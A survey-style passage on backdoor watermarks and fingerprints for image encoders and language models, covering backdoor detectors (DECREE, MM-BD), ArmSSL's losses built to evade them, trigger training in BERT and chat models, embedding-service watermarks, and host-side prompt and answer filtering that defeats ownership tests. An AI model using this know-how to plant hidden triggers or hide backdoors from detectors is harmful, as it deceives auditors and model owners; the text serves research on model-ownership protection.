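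A detector built for encoders can search for the cluster itself. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) noted that such clusters are unnatural. They measured the average similarity between the representations of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 pictures. In a clean encoder it was 0.22, and stamping a trigger on every picture raised it only to 0.29. In an encoder with a backdoor, the same trigger raised it to 0.99.

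Their detector, DECREE, is a form of trigger inversion that needs no classes. Like Neural Cleanse, it adjusts a pattern and a mask m, but here the aim is to

minimise |m|, subject to an average cosine above 0.99 between the stamped pictures

A clean encoder gives different pictures similar representations only if a patch covers most of what distinguishes them. DECREE reports a backdoor if a patch smaller than 10% of the largest possible input is enough. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image encoders, still tests against DECREE with the same threshold.

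DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds and also worked with pictures from outside the pre-training data, so almost any thief could run it. It can miss triggers that spread over the whole picture.

A thief who has already trained a downstream classifier can examine that instead. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, describe a test that needs no pictures at all and assumes nothing about the shape of the trigger. For each class c, it searches all possible inputs for the one with the largest margin,

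r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

where g_c(x) is the classifier's raw score for class c. A backdoor tends to give its target class an abnormally large margin. Wang and colleagues show why with a linear classifier, whose scores are g_c(x) = w_c · x. Suppose training has given every example a margin of at least τ. Then a picture x of class s satisfies (w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ. The same picture with a trigger v added has the target label t, so (w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ. Adding the two gives

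(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone thus favours the target over the source class by at least twice the margin that an ordinary example needs.

Wang and colleagues test whether the largest margin is abnormal by fitting a distribution to the margins of the other classes. If a share q of that distribution lies below the largest margin and there are K classes, the p-value is 1 − q^(K−1), and they report a backdoor when it is under 0.05. With ten classes, they would report a backdoor at q = 0.995 (p = 0.044) but not at q = 0.99 (p = 0.086).

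In *ArmSSL* (April 2026), Jiang, Gao and colleagues ran both detectors on the existing encoder watermarks. The triggers of SSLGuard and SSL-WM had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for ordinary pictures of the same class. DECREE identified all 64 marked encoders of each scheme, with one false alarm among 64 unmarked encoders in each test. MM-BD identified all 64 classifiers built on SSL-WM encoders, on each of four tasks, with no false alarms. The explanation from the linear classifier doesn't quite apply here, because the thief trains the classifier only on ordinary pictures. Presumably, an isolated cluster lets some inputs reach extreme scores that the classifier never learned to limit.

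DECREE also recovered patches that closely resembled the original triggers. This undermines one of Lv and colleagues' answers to piracy, that a thief can't replace the pattern because they can't reconstruct it. Their other suggestion, deriving the pattern by hashing the owner's name and a secret key, still stops a thief from claiming the recovered pattern as their own.

### Spreading the triggers out

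Feng and colleagues tried a backdoor that keeps its triggers apart. It evaded DECREE, which needed a patch of 14%, but its success rate on a downstream task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They count this drop in the detector's favour because an attacker wants the trigger to work every time, but 69.9% would be more than enough for an owner.

Jiang and colleagues' scheme, ArmSSL, requires each trigger to differ from the same picture without the stamp, but drops the requirement that triggers resemble one another. The owner clusters the unlabelled pre-training pictures by their representations, takes 200 pictures from one cluster (500 for ImageNet) and stamps a copy of each. She then embeds the watermark by fine-tuning the finished encoder with four losses.

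The verification loss pushes the two members of each pair to right angles:

L_wm = average of | cos( e(x), e(x_w) ) |

Here x is the ordinary picture and x_w its stamped copy. The entanglement loss gives the stamped copies somewhere to go. The owner takes representations a from the centres of the other clusters, assigns each stamped picture to one of them, and minimises

L_ent = average of ( 1 − cos( e(x_w), a ) )

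A stamped picture of a frog might end up among the lorries and the next one among the horses. These two losses are fairly compatible because pictures of different things are already far apart. In Feng and colleagues' clean encoder, random pictures had an average similarity of only 0.22.

The third loss, for distribution alignment, compares the stamped pictures as a group with ordinary ones. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups onto many random lines, sorts the positions on each line, and measures how far apart the sorted positions are. Suppose three ordinary pictures fall at 1, 3 and 5 on one line. Stamped pictures at 3, 3 and 3 have the same average, but the sorted positions differ by 2, 0 and 2. Stamped pictures at 2, 3 and 5 differ by only 1, 0 and 0. The loss therefore penalizes a tight cluster of stamped pictures, even in the middle of the ordinary data.

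The utility loss keeps the marked encoder's representations of ordinary pictures close to those of the original:

L_ref = 1 − average of cos( e(x), e_original(x) )

The owner minimises a weighted sum of all four loss terms. She leaves out the entanglement and alignment terms for the first few epochs so that the encoder learns to separate the pairs before it learns to hide them.

After this training, DECREE flagged 8 of 64 marked encoders and 2 of 64 unmarked ones, for an accuracy of 54.69%, compared with 50% for guessing. MM-BD flagged at most 4 of the 64 marked classifiers on any task, for an accuracy of 50% to 53%. Jiang and colleagues designed the losses with these two detectors in mind. A thief who has read the paper could look for other signs, such as a small patch that turns many representations away from their unstamped versions. Jiang and colleagues report no such search, and ordinary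 encoders may well have such patches too.

### The paired test

If the suspect service returns representations, the owner checks whether those of the ordinary and stamped pictures in each pair have low cosine similarity. If it returns a classifier's answers, she compares the classifier's confidence on the two pictures. A marked encoder maps the stamped picture to a different region of the representation space, which lowers confidence in the original answer, whereas the stamp should hardly change an unmarked encoder's output.

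The test requires the average drop to exceed a margin τ, which is 0.15 for encoders pre-trained on the smaller datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. With n pairs, an average drop d and a standard deviation s, the statistic is

t = (d − τ) / (s / √n)

Suppose the stamp lowers confidence by an average of 0.40 across 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and τ is 0.15. Then t is about 7, and the p-value is below one in a billion. If the average drop is only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about −18 and the p-value is practically 1.

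This explains the extreme p-values in the paper. With the full set of pairs, they were at most 10⁻¹⁵ for classifiers built directly on stolen encoders and nearly all between 0.95 and 1 for those built on unmarked encoders. Twenty pairs were enough to bring the p-value below 0.05 on four tasks, though on two of them it only fell to between 0.01 and 0.02.

A p-value of 10⁻⁹⁰ is very strong evidence that this classifier reacts to the stamp by more than τ, but it is not the probability of a false claim. That probability depends on how often unmarked encoders do the same, which only tests on unmarked encoders can show. Jiang and colleagues tested 64 of them, trained with the same or different data and settings, and made no false claims. With 64 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%, but the p-values were so close to 1 that it is probably much lower, at least for an honest owner.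 A dishonest owner could choose a stamp that hides the object in the picture, which would lower any classifier's confidence, so a judge would again have to test unmarked models.

The test also compares confidence scores, so it cannot be run if the thief returns only the top class. SSL-WM and AWEncoder can still work with such hard labels.

Watermarked encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 lost about half a percentage point of downstream accuracy. Those pre-trained on ImageNet lost 1.13 points on average and 2.26 at most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's finer categories leave less room for a side task. That can't be the only reason, because BYOL encoders pre-trained on ImageNette, which has only ten classes, lost 2.4 points on average.

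### Removing it from a stolen encoder

After the thief fine-tuned all layers on the downstream task, every p-value stayed below 10⁻⁹. The watermark also survived fine-tuning in DINOv2, a newer method that uses a vision transformer. Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, which they call high. Gan and colleagues had found that another watermark survived at that rate but failed at 0.02.

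Pruning 85% of the weights left most p-values very small. The exception was a traffic-sign classifier, which had a p-value of 0.01 and whose accuracy fell from 76% to 66%. Pruning 99% of the weights removed the watermark but also made the model useless.

Jiang and colleagues then considered three thieves who know something about the scheme. The first knows the trigger but not how the owner embedded it, and uses the same trigger to train a new backdoor into the encoder, so that stamped pictures of one class are assigned to another. The second knows the procedure and the owner's pictures but not the trigger. This thief stamps the pictures with a different pattern and trains the encoder to give the stamped and unstamped versions the same representation. The table shows what the two attacks did to classifiers built on a CIFAR-10 encoder.

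| Downstream task | Accuracy before | After the new backdoor | After unlearning with another trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 73.2% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| STL-10 | 77.7% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| Traffic signs | 76.4% | 68.8% | 69.1% |

No p-value rose above 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is reassuring about unlearning with the wrong trigger. Adding the new backdoor would be a strange choice for a thief who has the right trigger, because it trains the encoder to react even more strongly to the stamp.

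The strongest thief knows everything, including the trigger, the pictures and the losses, and has part of the pre-training data. This thief reverses the verification loss, training the encoder to match each stamped picture to its original, and gives this loss a weight ψ. At ψ = 0.5, both the watermark and the encoder were ruined. At ψ = 0.1, the watermark disappeared from classifiers for traffic signs and house numbers, but their accuracy fell by about 20%. On the other tasks, the p-values came very close to 0.05. Jiang and colleagues count those as successful verifications, but a p-value of nearly 0.05 is too weak to support an accusation of theft.

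The attack is also weaker than it could be. Its loss contains only the verification term, with nothing to preserve ordinary representations. A thief who knows the whole procedure would surely add the owner's utility loss, using the stolen encoder as the reference, and might then keep much more of the accuracy. The test on bare encoders has a similar gap. The attack had no effect at learning rates of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ and destroyed the encoder at 10⁻³, but Jiang and colleagues tried no rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, where a careful thief would look.

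### Surrogate encoders

In the ArmSSL experiments, Jiang and colleagues made every stolen encoder by copying, fine-tuning, pruning or retraining the owner's weights. They never trained a surrogate encoder on the protected encoder's outputs. Lv and colleagues left extraction to future work. Of these schemes, only SSLGuard has results for surrogate encoders, but DECREE finds SSLGuard's watermark every time.

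There is little reason to expect ArmSSL's watermark to carry over to a surrogate by itself. Its utility loss keeps the encoder's answers to ordinary queries almost the same as the unmarked encoder's, so a surrogate trained on them can learn little about the watermark. SSLGuard also keeps ordinary answers close to the original, and without a simulated surrogate in training, its watermark vanished from all three surrogates. An owner could try adding a simulated surrogate to ArmSSL's four losses, but it is unclear whether the triggers would then stay scattered enough to escape DECREE.

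## Watermarks in pre-trained language models

Many developers build on pre-trained language models, as they do on image encoders. The backdoors differ because language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a word can't contain a faint hidden pattern as an image can. The trigger is usually a rare word or an odd prompt. The secret answer is a fixed phrase or, in an encoder, a representation unlike that of ordinary text.

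Many researchers call a backdoor watermark in a language model a fingerprint, although image researchers use that word for distinctive traits a model already has. The name distinguishes it from statistical watermarks in generated text, which make a model slightly favour secretly chosen words so that somebody with the key can recognise its writing.

### Encoders for unknown tasks

BERT and RoBERTa are widely used text encoders. Customers fine-tune them with an added classifier, for instance to separate positive from negative film reviews. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022) placed a backdoor in the word-embedding layer, the table that gives each token its first vector. Xu, Wang and colleagues object in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) that this method required the owner to know the customer's task or data.

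*PLMmark* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) removed that condition. The owner signs a message about her identity, hashes the signature, and divides the hash by the size of the encoder's vocabulary. The remainder is the first trigger word's position in that vocabulary. To get the second word, she hashes the hash and repeats the division, and so on for up to six words.

She then makes trigger texts by inserting one of the words five times at random places in an ordinary text. The encoder learns to form seven groups, one for unaltered texts and one for each trigger word, by minimising

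L = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) · Σₚ log[ exp(vᵢ · vₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(vᵢ · vₐ / τ) ]

where vᵢ is the representation of text i, P(i) is the set of other texts in its group, p runs over that set, a runs over all other texts in the batch, and τ is a temperature. The loss is small when each text lies close to its own group and far from the rest. A second loss keeps the representations of unaltered texts near those of the original encoder.

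After this training, the model puts a trigger word sent alone in the same group as the texts that contain it. Suppose a film-review classifier labels the word "lined" alone as positive. The examiner inserts "lined" into negative reviews and measures the share that the classifier then labels positive. The watermark success rate is this share over all six trigger words. The test needs only hard labels and works whatever the customer's classes are.

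| Customer's task | Unmarked BERT | Marked BERT | Marked RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 10.2% | 99.6% | 95.0% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 17.4% | 99.9% | 86.1% |
| Offensive language | 40.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Spam | 1.0% | 98.8% | 70.1% |
| News topics | 4.7% | 91.8% | 68.4% |

These rates come from models already fine-tuned on the customer's task. Accuracy fell by at most about one point for BERT and 1.8 points for RoBERTa. Li and colleagues set the threshold 50 points above the unmarked rate for the same task, which is sensible because five stray words often changed an unmarked model's classification of offensive language. On the two-class film reviews, the watermark's success rate stayed very high after the thief pruned 80% of the neurons and fine-tuned the rest. Resetting the encoder's last layers hardly affected it.

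The signature gives less protection than Li and colleagues suggest. A forger can try messages until the hash picks six words that already sway the classifier, as with the signed pixel patterns of 2019. Li and colleagues argue that the forger would have to find six suitable words first and then work backwards through the hash. If one word in ten swayed the classifier, about one message in a million would succeed, so the search would be quick. A commitment dated before the suspect model's release would stop the forger from testing words on that model. The isolated groups are a second weakness, since such clusters revealed the watermarks in image encoders. A thief could insert each vocabulary word into a few sentences and look for words that make the representations collapse together. Li and colleagues report no such search.

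*NSmark* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier PLMmark, warns that existing watermarks for these models are vulnerable to a linear functionality equivalence attack. The thief multiplies the representations by an invertible matrix, which scrambles them without losing information, and lets the next layer undo the change. The attack is most damaging when the owner compares representations with a stored vector. PLMmark compares only labels, so it should be less vulnerable.

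Later designs try to avoid training the encoder. *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (2024) adds layers trained to pass ordinary text through unchanged but make all outputs about equally likely when the trigger is present. Deleting these layers reportedly ruins the model, which is surprising since they are trained not to affect ordinary text. *VertMark* (2026) needs no training. The owner overwrites the embeddings of rare trigger words so that the model treats them like certain common words. The watermark reportedly survives pruning, extraction and targeted removal, with varying reductions in the model's usefulness.

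### Chat models with secret prompts

Xu and colleagues watermarked 11 generative models with up to 13 billion weights. Short triggers didn't survive fine-tuning, after which the rare string "cf" had a success rate of 0% in ten of the models. They therefore made each trigger a long jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". They trained the models to answer every trigger with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Ten triggers and 50 ordinary instructions were enough to train the watermark into a 13-billion-weight model in under a minute.

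Their best-known result comes from a white-box test, in which every trigger still worked in all 51 models they fine-tuned from the original 11. The owner trains only the embedding layer and a small private add-on, the adapter. To verify the watermark, she takes the embedding layer from the suspect model, attaches the adapter, and puts both into her own published model. The test uses none of the suspect model's other weights, so changes to them can't affect the score. Popular fine-tuning methods such as LoRA train small additions and leave the embeddings unchanged, so the test is guaranteed to succeed on models fine-tuned that way. The test gives useful evidence of where the embedding layer came from, but the 100% success rate is little evidence of how well the rest of a model retains a backdoor.

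The black-box version, which the owner trains into all the weights, did much worse at first. On average, between 32% and 78% of its triggers survived fine-tuning, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues then phrased the trigger as a request to decrypt a message and trained the model to predict only the answer, not the jumble. After these changes, all the triggers survived in 11 of 12 fine-tuned models, and 75% survived in the twelfth. With the new wording, however, 36% of similar prompts with different jumbles also produced the secret answer in one fine-tuned model, so a thief who knows the template could discover the answer by guessing.

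Instructional Fingerprinting did less well in tests by others. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), fine-tuning on French conversations removed every trigger from two smaller models and left 40% in Llama 3.1 8B. The method also doesn't show who added their triggers first. When three parties added triggers to one model in turn, all three sets worked. Xu and colleagues present this as a way to record a chain of licences, much as software developers keep earlier copyright notices, but someone who steals a model can also add triggers to it.

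### Paid embedding services

Some companies sell embeddings, which are representations of text that customers use for search or classification. A thief can buy embeddings for a collection of texts and train a surrogate to reproduce them. *Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) presents EmbMarker, a watermark designed for this case. Like DAWN for classifiers, EmbMarker alters the service's outputs, here the embeddings it returns, and leaves the model unchanged, so it does not protect against theft of the weights.

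To get triggers into a thief's ordinary queries, EmbMarker uses 20 ordinary words, each of which appears in between 0.5% and 1% of texts. The owner also picks a secret target embedding e_t. For a text containing q different trigger words, with original embedding e_o, the service computes

e = (1 − Q) · e_o + Q · e_t, with Q = min(q, 4) / 4

and scales the result to length 1. One trigger word mixes three parts of the original with one part of the target, and four replace the original entirely. Most affected texts contain only one trigger word, so customers notice little.

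To test a suspect service, the owner sends it texts made of four trigger words and texts made of four ordinary words. If the embeddings of the trigger texts are closer to e_t, the service probably comes from a surrogate. Peng and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity and compare the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution. They accept a claim if the p-value is below 0.005.

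They simulated the theft with embeddings from an OpenAI service and a BERT-based surrogate. The table shows the difference in average cosine similarity between the two groups.

| Texts used as queries | Surrogate of unmarked service | Surrogate of marked service | Marked, after a coordinate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.001 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| MIND news | −0.008 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| AG News | 0.007 | 0.129 | 0.086 |
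| Emails | −0.002 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

The differences were small, but the p-values for the marked surrogates were all below 0.00001, and classification accuracy barely changed. An older backdoor with a single rare trigger word failed the test on all four collections because the thief's texts seldom or never contained that word. The surrogates also reacted to four trigger words together, even though no query had contained that many, so they must have combined what they learned from single words.

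The last column concerns a thief who disguises each embedding by moving every number in it one place along. This preserves all similarities between the thief's own embeddings but makes comparisons with e_t useless. Peng and colleagues therefore choose a target text instead of a target vector. The owner asks the suspect service for that text's embedding and compares the service's other embeddings with it. The same fix works against any transformation that preserves lengths and angles.

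A single target direction is still easy to attack. *WARDEN* (2024) describes a thief who compares the purchased embeddings with those of another model, finds texts whose embeddings the service has distorted in an unusual way, and removes what the distortions have in common. This attack eliminated EmbMarker's watermark. WARDEN's watermark uses several secret directions, each with a separate verification test, so the thief has more directions to find.

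### Thousands of triggers

An owner may be able to use each trigger for only one accusation, because the suspect can block it afterwards. An owner who gives each customer a differently marked copy needs even more triggers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 triggers into Llama 3.1 8B without significantly reducing its performance. Earlier schemes could add a few hundred at most before the model got worse or the triggers became easy to recognise.

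Perinucleus sampling starts from the beginning of a natural English sentence and chooses a plausible but unlikely continuation. The owner ranks the possible next tokens by the model's own probabilities and skips the most likely ones until their total reaches 80%. She then picks one of the next three at random. If the probabilities are 50%, 20%, 15%, 5%, 3% and 2%, she skips the first three and picks one of the others. The model needs little training to produce the chosen token because it already gives that token some probability, whereas a random word would require a larger change to the model.

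The price is a higher risk of chance matches. With a random choice among k tokens, an unmarked model matches each trigger with probability at most 1/k. For M triggers, the chance of at least m matches is then no more than

exp( −(2/M) · (m − M/k)² )

With 100 triggers and k = 3, the risk of a false claim is below one in a million if the owner requires 60 matches. This threshold is practical only if most of the triggers still work. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset, the model still gave the secret answer to 77% of 1,024 triggers and more than 60% of 8,192.

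Nasery and colleagues also tested model merging, which averages the weights of two related models to combine their abilities. When they merged the marked model with Llama's chat version in equal shares, 61% of the triggers survived. Only 11% survived when the marked model's share was 20%, but a thief who used so little of the marked model would also lose most of what it had learned.

Customers who pool their copies of a model can compare the answers and withhold any that differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each trigger to a random 24.3% of the copies. When three customers collude, about 29 of the 2,048 triggers are in all three of their copies. The copies give the same answers to those triggers, so the group has no reason to withhold them. An innocent customer's copy contains only about seven of the 29. In simulations with 2,048 copies, the owner almost always identified at least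 one of the three colluding customers.

Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that the host attaches to every query, reduced the success rate from 99% to 55%. Including system prompts in the watermark training brought it back to 98.5%. But in the 2025 comparison on semantically conditioned watermarks, the success rate of scalable fingerprints was zero in two of three models after a system prompt, and in all three after fine-tuning on French conversations. The difference in data doesn't easily explain the fine-tuning result, because Nasery and colleagues had found less forgetting when the fine-tuning data was less like the triggers, and French conversations are quite unlike English sentence openings.

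### Filtering prompts and answers

Black-box comparison has worked in practice. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders used such tests to show that it derived from another group's model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a thief who hosts the model expects the test. They attacked ten schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with roughly one and eight billion weights. Their attacks leave the stolen weights unchanged and rely on the thief's control of the model's inputs and outputs.

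Some schemes search for strange strings of tokens that make the model produce a chosen answer. The host can use a small language model to measure how improbable each prompt is and refuse the most improbable ones. This defeated all three such schemes in the test with hardly any loss for ordinary users. Natural-looking prompts get past that filter, but the host can still detect the watermark from the answer, because a model usually produces a memorised secret answer with far more confidence than an ordinary one. The host can then steer the model to another word. Perinucleus triggers also failed against this attack. Owners can't avoid it simply by training the watermark more gently, because triggers with less confident answers disappear sooner in fine-tuning.

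As with the wrappers around stolen image classifiers, filtering works only while the owner has no access to the weights.

The paper's summary lists eight schemes as completely evaded, one at 94% and one at 65%. These figures depend on what counts as a match. Suppose the trigger is a question about the capital of France and the secret answer is "Paris". A host that blocks "Paris" as the first word may still return "The capital of France is Paris". Under an exact-match test, this counts as a successful removal, although the response still contains the secret answer. The table shows how the simplest attack did against Instructional Fingerprinting under different matching rules.

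| What the owner counts as a match | Triggers evaded |
|---|---|
| The answer begins with exactly the expected tokens | 100% |
| The answer begins with the expected text | 80% |
| The secret keyword appears anywhere in the answer | 38% |

A more elaborate attack, which looks ahead for words that recur in possible answers, raised the last figure to 87.5%. Lenient rules therefore help the owner but do not make the watermark safe. They also make chance matches more likely, which raises the threshold.

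Even a high evasion rate may leave enough evidence to identify a watermarked model. For Chain & Hash, which pairs unusual questions with random words, the detailed results show 95% evasion when the secret word may appear anywhere. With 128 triggers, about six would still work. If an unmarked model gave each secret word once in 1,000 tries, six or more matches would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

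The semantically conditioned watermark, the scheme with 65% evasion, combines a backdoor with a text watermark. The model learns to favour secretly chosen words only when asked about a certain subject, such as health. Nasery and colleagues learned some of those words from the model's other output and suppressed them. After the attack, 35 of 100 answers still had a p-value below 0.01, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. An owner who pools the answers could easily prove ownership, unless the host learns the subject and blocks it.

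*KinGuard* (2026) also tests ownership without requiring an exact answer from the model. The owner trains the model on private stories about family relationships and later checks whether it completes them better than comparable stories that weren't in its training data. A host shouldn't be able to defeat this kind of test by blocking one expected word, but one that recognises the stories could.

### Surrogates of language models

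Training a surrogate on a language model's written answers has become a separate test for watermarks in 2026. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) ties a fingerprint called PROSE to one kind of question, here school mathematics problems. In its test, the thief trained a surrogate on 1,000 of the protected model's answers, some to mathematics problems and others to general instructions.

| Mathematics problems among the 1,000 queries | Fingerprint found in 100 mathematics answers |
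|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 400 | 89 |
| 800 | 93 |

The threshold is 22, so 50 relevant queries were enough. Answers to general instructions never showed the fingerprint. As with EmbMarker, the watermark carries over because ordinary queries contain the trigger. A thief could avoid copying the watermark by not asking mathematics questions, but would then copy little of the model's mathematical ability.

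*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) searches for additions to a prompt that change the model's answer in a chosen way, without planting anything in the model. In a Llama 2 surrogate trained on a Mistral model's answers, 88% of these prompts worked, compared with 31% before that training. Three earlier fingerprints matched the surrogate no better after the training than before it. Because 31% is high for a model that had copied nothing, the owner would have to set the threshold well above it. The method can scatter the added tokens through the question to get past filters for improbable prompts.

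Owners can also mark a model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) alters a teacher model's text so that the owner can recognise a student model trained on it. This works only if the owner keeps the weights private and offers the model as a service, because anyone who has the weights can generate text without the mark.
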